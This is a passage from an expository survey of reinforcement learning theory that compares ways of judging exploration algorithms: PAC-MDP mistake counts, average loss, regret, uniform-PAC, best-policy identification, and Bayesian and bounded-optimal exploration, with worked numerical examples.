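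Linear optimal values don't always prevent this failure either. The 2023 paper by Kane and colleagues cites lower bounds exponential in the smaller of d and H. These bounds apply when the number of actions grows with d and the agent sees features only for states it has sampled.

### Should computation be part of the definition?

Much of the theory treats sample complexity separately from computation. Li's thesis covers only statistical complexity. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (Steier, 2025) surveys results from 2018 to 2025 and sorts them by how the agent gets its data, what structure the problem has and what the agent must deliver, but not by computation.

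It makes sense to study samples first because a lower bound on samples holds however fast computers become, while the computational lower bounds above all depend on conjectures. If an agent needs exponentially many samples, its running time is also exponential. A polynomial sample bound shows where an efficient algorithm might exist. For linear Bellman completeness, efficient algorithms were found between 2024 and 2026, after the sample bound was known.

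Computational lower bounds also vary in how much they prove. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026) advises approaching them "with a critical eye", because some hardness conjectures are more likely to hold than others and many results concern only the worst case. The proof by Kane and colleagues uses the hardest formulas, whereas modern solvers handle most formulas with 100 variables almost instantly. Golowich and colleagues' noisy code is stronger evidence because it is hard on average over randomly chosen secrets. But PAC-MDP sample bounds are also worst-case, so anyone who accepts them can't dismiss computational hardness for that reason alone.

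The main argument for bounding computation as well as samples is that the agent has to run. Ke and colleagues write that inefficient computation "severely limits the practical applicability" of many algorithms with good sample bounds. Some differences between assumptions are also not visible from sample bounds alone. Linear optimal values and linear Bellman completeness both allow learning from polynomially many samples, but with deterministic transitions and few actions, only linear Bellman completeness is known to allow fast computation.

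These arguments partly address different questions, so one can sensibly study samples first and still refuse to call an algorithm efficient until someone has bounded its computation. The 2009 definition requires such a bound, which adds little difficulty for finite tables because planning there takes polynomial time. For larger environments, classifying computation only as tractable or intractable is too crude. Golowich and colleagues point out that without any oracle, block MDPs with deterministic transitions look as intractable as the hardest block MDPs, even though regression is enough to explore them. With a powerful enough oracle, all block MDPs look easy. A claim of efficiency in such environments therefore means little unless it specifies the oracle.

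## Other standards for judging exploration

Kakade's count includes every step on which the agent is more than ε below optimal, however large the loss. With ε = 0.1, a loss of 0.11 counts the same as a loss of 10, and a loss of 0.09 doesn't count. Other standards add up the losses, require a finished policy, or compare the agent with something other than the best policy for its environment, so an algorithm that does well by one standard can do badly by another.

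### Average loss

Average loss, which Strehl and Littman propose, uses the rewards the agent actually received. In a run of H steps, the loss at step t is

V*(s_t) − (r_t + γr_{t+1} + … + γ^{H−t}r_H)

The loss at each step is the optimal value of the current state minus the discounted reward the agent collects from then until the run ends. The average loss is the mean of these losses over all H steps of the run. An algorithm is PAC-MDP in this sense if, for any ε and δ, there is a polynomial run length H for which the average loss is below ε with probability at least 1−δ.

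H has to be large because V* includes rewards from after the end of the run. Suppose γ = 0.9 and an agent receives the maximum reward of 1 on every step. Its loss is 10 − 1 = 9 on the last step, 8.1 on the step before, and so on, for a total of about 90. The average falls below 0.1 only in runs of more than 900 steps.

Strehl and Littman prove that few poor steps imply a low average loss. The proof first deals with luck, by comparing the agent's rewards with its own expected value V^A instead of with V*. The difference is zero on average, but the differences at neighbouring steps depend on many of the same rewards, so they aren't independent. The proof therefore breaks them down into one-step surprises:

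Y_t = V^A(c_t) − (r_t + γV^A(c_{t+1}))

Each surprise has an expected value of zero given everything that happened before, so Azuma's lemma applies. In the running example, about six million steps are enough to bring the average effect of luck below ε with probability 0.95.

The rest of the loss is the gap between V* and V^A, which is at most ε on a good step and at most 10 on a poor one. In a run of T steps, at most C of them poor, the poor steps add at most 10C/T to the average loss, which is at most ε when T is at least 100C. Including the losses from luck and the cut-off at the end, the average loss is at most 4ε, and running the algorithm with ε/4 reduces this bound to ε. Even before that adjustment, R-MAX's bound of 4×10¹³ poor steps requires a run of 4×10¹⁵ steps.

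(In the 2005 version of the proof, Strehl and Littman applied Azuma's lemma to the good steps only. The 2008 paper, which corrects errors in the earlier one, applies it to all steps and separates the good from the poor afterwards.)

A bound on average loss does not imply a bound on the number of poor steps. An agent that loses 5 on 1% of its steps and nothing on the others has an average loss of 0.05, but its count of poor steps grows without limit. Strehl and Littman consider average loss generally the more desirable measure, since the agent's purpose is to collect reward, but they find the count easier to analyse. Their theorem lets them prove a bound on the count and derive one on average loss from it.

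### Regret

Regret adds up all the shortfalls, however small. For tasks with episodes, Dann, Lattimore and Brunskill (2017), in *Unifying PAC and Regret*, define it as

R(T) = Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δ_T

where Δ_k is the difference in expected reward between the best policy and the one the agent follows in episode k. The table compares four agents over a million episodes, with ε = 0.1 and a largest possible loss of 10 per episode.

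| Agent | Poor episodes | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| 0.09 below optimal in every episode | 0 | 90,000 |
| 10 below in 1,000 episodes, otherwise optimal | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 0.2 below in 5,000 episodes, otherwise optimal | 5,000 | 1,000 |
| 1 below in episodes 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, otherwise optimal | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The first agent has the best count but the worst regret, which grows linearly with the number of episodes. Dann and colleagues point out that many PAC algorithms may behave this way, because they stop learning once they find a policy within ε of optimal. R-MAX, for example, ignores any further data from a state-action pair after m visits.

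The fourth agent never stops making mistakes, although its regret grows only as the square root of T, which is about the best possible rate in the worst case. Some algorithms designed for low regret also keep returning to bad actions. They add a bonus proportional to √(ln T/n) to an action's estimated value, where n is the number of times the agent has tried the action. While the agent does not try an action, n stays fixed and T grows, so the bonus eventually becomes large enough for the agent to try the action again.

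Regret also doesn't show how large individual mistakes are. Dann and colleagues give the example of a drug trial, where a few severe complications and many minor side effects can add up to the same regret. The count of poor episodes has a similar weakness, since it ignores how far each one falls below the threshold.

*Regret Bounds for Discounted MDPs* (2020) and several later papers define the regret of an agent in one unbroken run as the sum of the differences between V* and the agent's value at each step. A single wrong action counts many times in this sum because it also lowers the agent's value on earlier steps. In the earlier example, where an agent lost one unit of reward at step 100, the regret is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, or almost 10. Traps still add little regret, just as they add little to Kakade's count. The agent that went right on its first move and lost everything has a regret of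 9, all from that first step. Research on average reward has mostly avoided the problem of traps by assuming that the best long-run average is the same from every starting state.

A bound on the count does give a bound on regret, as *Provably Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Discounted MDPs with Feature Mapping* (2020) shows in a few lines. Suppose an algorithm has at most C/ε² poor steps. Each loses at most 1/(1−γ), and each of the other steps loses at most ε, so

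R(T) ≤ C/(ε²(1−γ)) + εT

With C = 10⁶, γ = 0.9 and T = 10¹⁰, the best choice of ε is about 0.13, and the regret bound is about 1.9×10⁹. If T is 1,000 times larger and ε is chosen again, the bound is 100 times larger, because it grows as T^(2/3). If ε is fixed, the term εT eventually dominates and the bound grows linearly with T. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Discounted MDPs* (2020) proves a regret bound directly, and that bound grows only as √T. Dann and colleagues show that the loss from converting a count into a regret bound is unavoidable, since some algorithms with a count of order 1/ε² have regret of order T^(2/3).

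Expected regret, which averages over all runs, conflicts with the count more directly. Dann and colleagues prove that no algorithm can have both a finite PAC bound for small ε and expected regret that grows more slowly than T in every environment. Suppose action a gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.6, and action b does so with probability 0.5 in environment X and 0.7 in environment Y. An agent with a finite count in X must have some chance of never trying b again after some number of tries N. Any record with N tries of b is at least 0.6^N times as likely in Y as in X, because a reward from b is more likely in Y and no reward is 0.6 times as likely. The agent therefore also has some chance of abandoning b in Y, where b is the better action. It then loses an average of 0.1 per step forever, so its expected regret is linear in T however small that chance is.

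A regret bound that holds with high probability does not guarantee low expected regret. An algorithm that follows a bad policy throughout 5% of its runs can satisfy a regret bound with probability 0.95 and still have linear expected regret. Strehl and Littman were therefore wrong, in the case of regret, to describe their high-probability results as stronger than results on expected regret.

### Uniform-PAC

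Dann and colleagues proposed a standard called uniform-PAC. An algorithm meets it if, with probability at least 1−δ, for every ε > 0 simultaneously, the number of episodes in which it is more than ε below optimal is at most a polynomial in S, A, the episode length H, 1/ε and ln(1/δ). Meeting this standard implies both a bound on that number for any given ε and low regret with high probability.

A uniform-PAC algorithm has to meet the bounds for every accuracy ε in the same run, not just for one that the user chose beforehand. For example, it can't settle at 0.09 below optimal, because it would then exceed its limit for ε = 0.05. With probability at least 1−δ, its shortfall from optimal converges to zero.

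Adding up the counts of poor episodes over all values of ε gives a bound on regret, the total shortfall. An episode with a shortfall of 0.3 is poor for every ε below 0.3, so the total shortfall is the area under a graph of the number of poor episodes against ε. If that number is at most C/ε² for every ε, and never more than T, the area is at most 2√(CT). With C = 10⁶ and T = 10¹⁰, this is 2×10⁸, about a tenth of the bound obtained above with the best single ε.

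To be uniform-PAC, an algorithm must keep learning forever, so its proof must cover infinitely many estimates. The union bound still works if later estimates get smaller shares of δ. For example, the n-th estimate for a pair can get a share proportional to 1/n², because the sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … is finite (about 1.64). Strehl and Littman had already divided δ this way in 2005, in their first analysis of MBIE.

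Dann and colleagues' algorithm, UBEV, uses a tighter method based on the law of the iterated logarithm, a theorem about how far a running average strays from its mean. The width of its confidence intervals is

√( (2 ln ln n + ln(18SAH/δ)) / n )

where n counts visits to a state-action pair at a particular step of the episode. For n = 10¹², ln n is about 28 but ln ln n is only about 3.3. The width also doesn't depend on the total number of episodes, so a bad action that the agent has stopped trying does not regain its appeal merely because time passes.

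UBEV's number of poor episodes is at most of order

(SAH⁴/ε²) · min(1 + εS²A, S)

up to logarithmic factors. For the grid with ten-step episodes and ε = 0.1, that is 4×10¹⁰. The extra factor of S disappears only for very small ε, below about 1/(S²A), which is 0.000025 in the grid.

Dann and colleagues called uniform-PAC the new "gold-standard" for theoretical guarantees, but they noted that their definition and results did not directly apply to runs without episodes. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Uniform Last-Iterate Guarantee for Bandits and Reinforcement Learning*, object that because uniform-PAC does not limit when mistakes happen, an algorithm that satisfies it may still follow a terrible policy in some very late episode, which is unacceptable in a clinical trial. Their alternative, which implies uniform-PAC, requires that, with probability at least 1−δ, the shortfall in every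 round t stays below a limit that shrinks as t grows, ideally at a rate of about 1/√t.

Liu and colleagues prove that optimistic algorithms can't reach that rate, even in problems with a single state. Algorithms that permanently eliminate bad actions can, and they give one for MDPs with episodes. In a continuous run without episodes, no algorithm could meet such a standard in every environment, because the divided grid rules out any deadline for mistakes.

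### Best-policy identification

All these standards measure how the agent performs while it learns. Best-policy identification instead evaluates the policy that the agent outputs after deciding to stop. Darwiche Domingues and colleagues define such an algorithm by its rule for choosing actions, its rule for stopping and the policy it recommends. With probability at least 1−δ, that policy's value must be less than ε below the optimal value, averaged over the possible start states. The sample complexity is the number of episodes before the agent stops, including those in which it acted well.

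An agent that happens to follow the best policy from the first episode has no poor episodes. But it can't stop until it has enough evidence that no other policy is much better, and collecting that evidence may require trying worse policies.

One can convert either kind of guarantee into the other. If an agent stops within B episodes and then always follows its recommended policy, it has at most B poor episodes, apart from the allowed chance of failure. Conversely, if an agent has at most F poor episodes, it can run for 20F episodes and recommend the policy from one of them at random, with at most a 5% chance of picking a poor one. Regret bounds convert similarly, since a policy picked at random has an expected shortfall equal to the average regret. *Optimistic Planning by Regularized Dynamic Programming* (2023) uses regret in this way, as a step towards outputting a good policy.

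In the worst case, the two standards require similar amounts of experience. In the earlier example with 88 states, Darwiche Domingues and colleagues' lower bound for identification is about 53,000 episodes on average, twice their figure for the count.

Both bounds come from the same family of environments. The agent chooses how long to wait in a first state, walks down a branching tree to one of many leaves, and takes an action there. It then reaches a good state or a bad one with equal probability, except that one combination of waiting time, leaf and action makes the good state more likely. The problem is therefore like a slot machine with about HSA arms. The same environments show that, for any algorithm, expected regret can grow as √(H³SAT).

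### Bayes-optimal exploration

A Bayesian agent, the ideal explorer from the first section, starts with a probability for every possible MDP. The Bayes-optimal policy maximises expected reward under this prior, so the agent explores only when it expects the information to bring in at least as much reward as it gives up by exploring.

This standard conflicts with the count of poor steps in the earlier lever example. Leaving the lever alone is worth 5, and pulling it is worth 9 in environment X and nothing in Y. If the prior gives X a probability of 1%, pulling is worth 0.09 on average, so a Bayesian agent never pulls. If the agent is in X, all its steps are poor. A PAC-MDP algorithm has to pull the lever with probability at least 0.95, however unlikely X is. If the prior is right, pulling usually gives up a value of 5 and gains nothing.

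*Near-Bayesian Exploration in Polynomial Time* (Kolter and Ng, 2009) argues that PAC-MDP algorithms are generally too cautious, collecting far more evidence than a Bayesian agent would. Its algorithm, BEB ("Bayesian exploration bonus"), adds β/(1+n) to the reward of a state-action pair, where n is the number of observations of that pair, including any supplied by the prior. MBIE-EB, a similar PAC-MDP algorithm, adds β/√n. With β = 1 and n = 10,000, the bonuses are about 0.0001 for BEB and 0.01 for MBIE-EB.

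Kolter and Ng prove that an algorithm whose bonus shrinks faster than 1/√n can't be PAC-MDP, because the typical error in an average shrinks as 1/√n and the bonus eventually becomes too small to make up for bad luck. Suppose action a gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.75, and action b always gives 0.703, which the agent knows. With a bonus of 1/n, an agent rewarded on at most 14 of its first 22 tries of a estimates a's reward at 0.68 or less. It then switches to b permanently, since trying b gives it no new information about a. The chance of so few rewards is about 16%. A bonus of 1/√22, or 0.21, would have kept it trying a.

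Kolter and Ng also show that BEB's bonus, with β = 2H², is at least as large as anything a Bayesian agent could gain from updating its beliefs within its horizon of H steps. They conclude that Bayesian exploration isn't PAC-MDP either.

How much an agent loses this way depends on β. With H = 10, the theorem about BEB sets β to 200, and the loss in the same proof is then only about 0.0002 per step, far too little to matter at ε = 0.1. Kolter and Ng say that the result implies relatively little suboptimality. But they found that much smaller values of β work better in practice, and these make the agent more likely to settle on the wrong action.

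BEB comes within ε of the Bayes-optimal value on all but about SAH⁶/ε² steps, ignoring logarithms. With S = 100, A = 4, H = 10 and ε = 0.1, this is about 4×10¹⁰ steps, compared with 4×10¹³ for MBIE-EB. Kolter and Ng acknowledge that the two figures measure different things. BEB's value is an average over the environments the agent believes possible, so the agent can satisfy the bound while doing badly in the real environment.

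On a chain of five states, BEB collected more reward than MBIE-EB when both used their best settings. Weak priors made little difference to BEB, but a strong but wrong prior harmed it because the agent behaved as if it had already made many observations. Ma and Lee's two-action example with a misleading prior is a more extreme version of this problem.

The other objection to the Bayesian standard is that planning for everything the agent might learn usually takes too much computation. With one state and two actions that either win or lose, there are 176,851 possible records of wins and losses after 100 tries. Gittins indices solve problems with one state, but Kolter and Ng note that they don't extend to general MDPs. BEB avoids this computation by planning as if the agent's beliefs will never change and using its bonus in place of the value of information.

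### Bounded-optimal exploration

Kawaguchi's *Bounded Optimal Exploration in MDP* also argues that PAC-MDP algorithms explore too much, but the standard it proposes instead doesn't require a prior. The agent must do nearly as well as it could with the best model it might reach after h more observations of each state-action pair.

Suppose a move succeeds 80% of the time, but the agent has seen only 4 successes in 10 tries. After 10 more tries, its estimate could be anywhere from 4/20 to 14/20, so the closest it can get to the true rate is 70%. With h = 10, the agent's target is therefore the optimal value in a model where the move succeeds 70% of the time. With h = 20, its estimate could reach 24/30, which is 80%.

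An algorithm is PAC-RMDP(h), where R stands for "reachable", if it comes within ε of this target after polynomially many steps. The target must also be within ε of V* for some polynomial value of h. At that value, PAC-RMDP(h) implies PAC-MDP; smaller values give weaker guarantees. The definition again requires good behaviour at every step after a certain time, though Kawaguchi's main theorem bounds the number of exceptions, as Kakade does.

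The algorithm assumes that the next h observations of every state-action pair will all lead to the best possible state. After n real observations, this assumption has weight h/(n+h), so its influence fades roughly as 1/n, while errors in the model shrink only as 1/√n. The agent therefore stops exploring deliberately long before its model is accurate, but it keeps improving the model with whatever it observes. With different settings of h, the algorithm reproduces MBIE or a near-Bayesian algorithm called BOLT.

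In an experiment on the five-state chain with γ = 0.95, this algorithm collected more reward than MBIE, BEB and BOLT. MBIE did reasonably well only with settings that make its guarantee empty. No value on the chain can exceed 20, so an ε of 20 or more allows any behaviour. This is a fair criticism of how researchers test PAC-MDP algorithms, but a small h removes the guarantee that the agent will eventually do nearly as well as possible.

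### Which standard researchers use

Most reinforcement learning research now measures performance by regret, according to Steier's 2025 survey of PAC results. Steier prefers PAC guarantees where mistakes have serious consequences, as in clinical trials and self-driving cars. But the survey defines these guarantees by the quality of the policy an agent outputs after a set number of episodes. This definition is closer to best-policy identification than to Kakade's count.

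The survey says that uniform-PAC links PAC and regret, and that sufficiently tight regret bounds convert back into PAC guarantees. The conversion works for an output policy, which the agent can pick at random from those it used during its run, but it doesn't bound the total number of errors. For example, an agent that errs in episodes 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on can have sublinear regret even though its errors continue without limit.

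Kakade's count has stayed in use longest in the setting he designed it for, a single unbroken run with discounting. *Slowly Changing Adversarial Bandit Algorithms are Efficient for Discounted MDPs* (2022) describes it as a common measure there, while bandit researchers mostly use regret. Regret has since become more common in the discounted setting too. Ji and Li call regret the natural and widely accepted metric, and point out that even an optimal bound on the count converts into a very suboptimal bound on regret. New bounds on the count still appear, including one that Ma and Lee proved for EUBRL in 2025.
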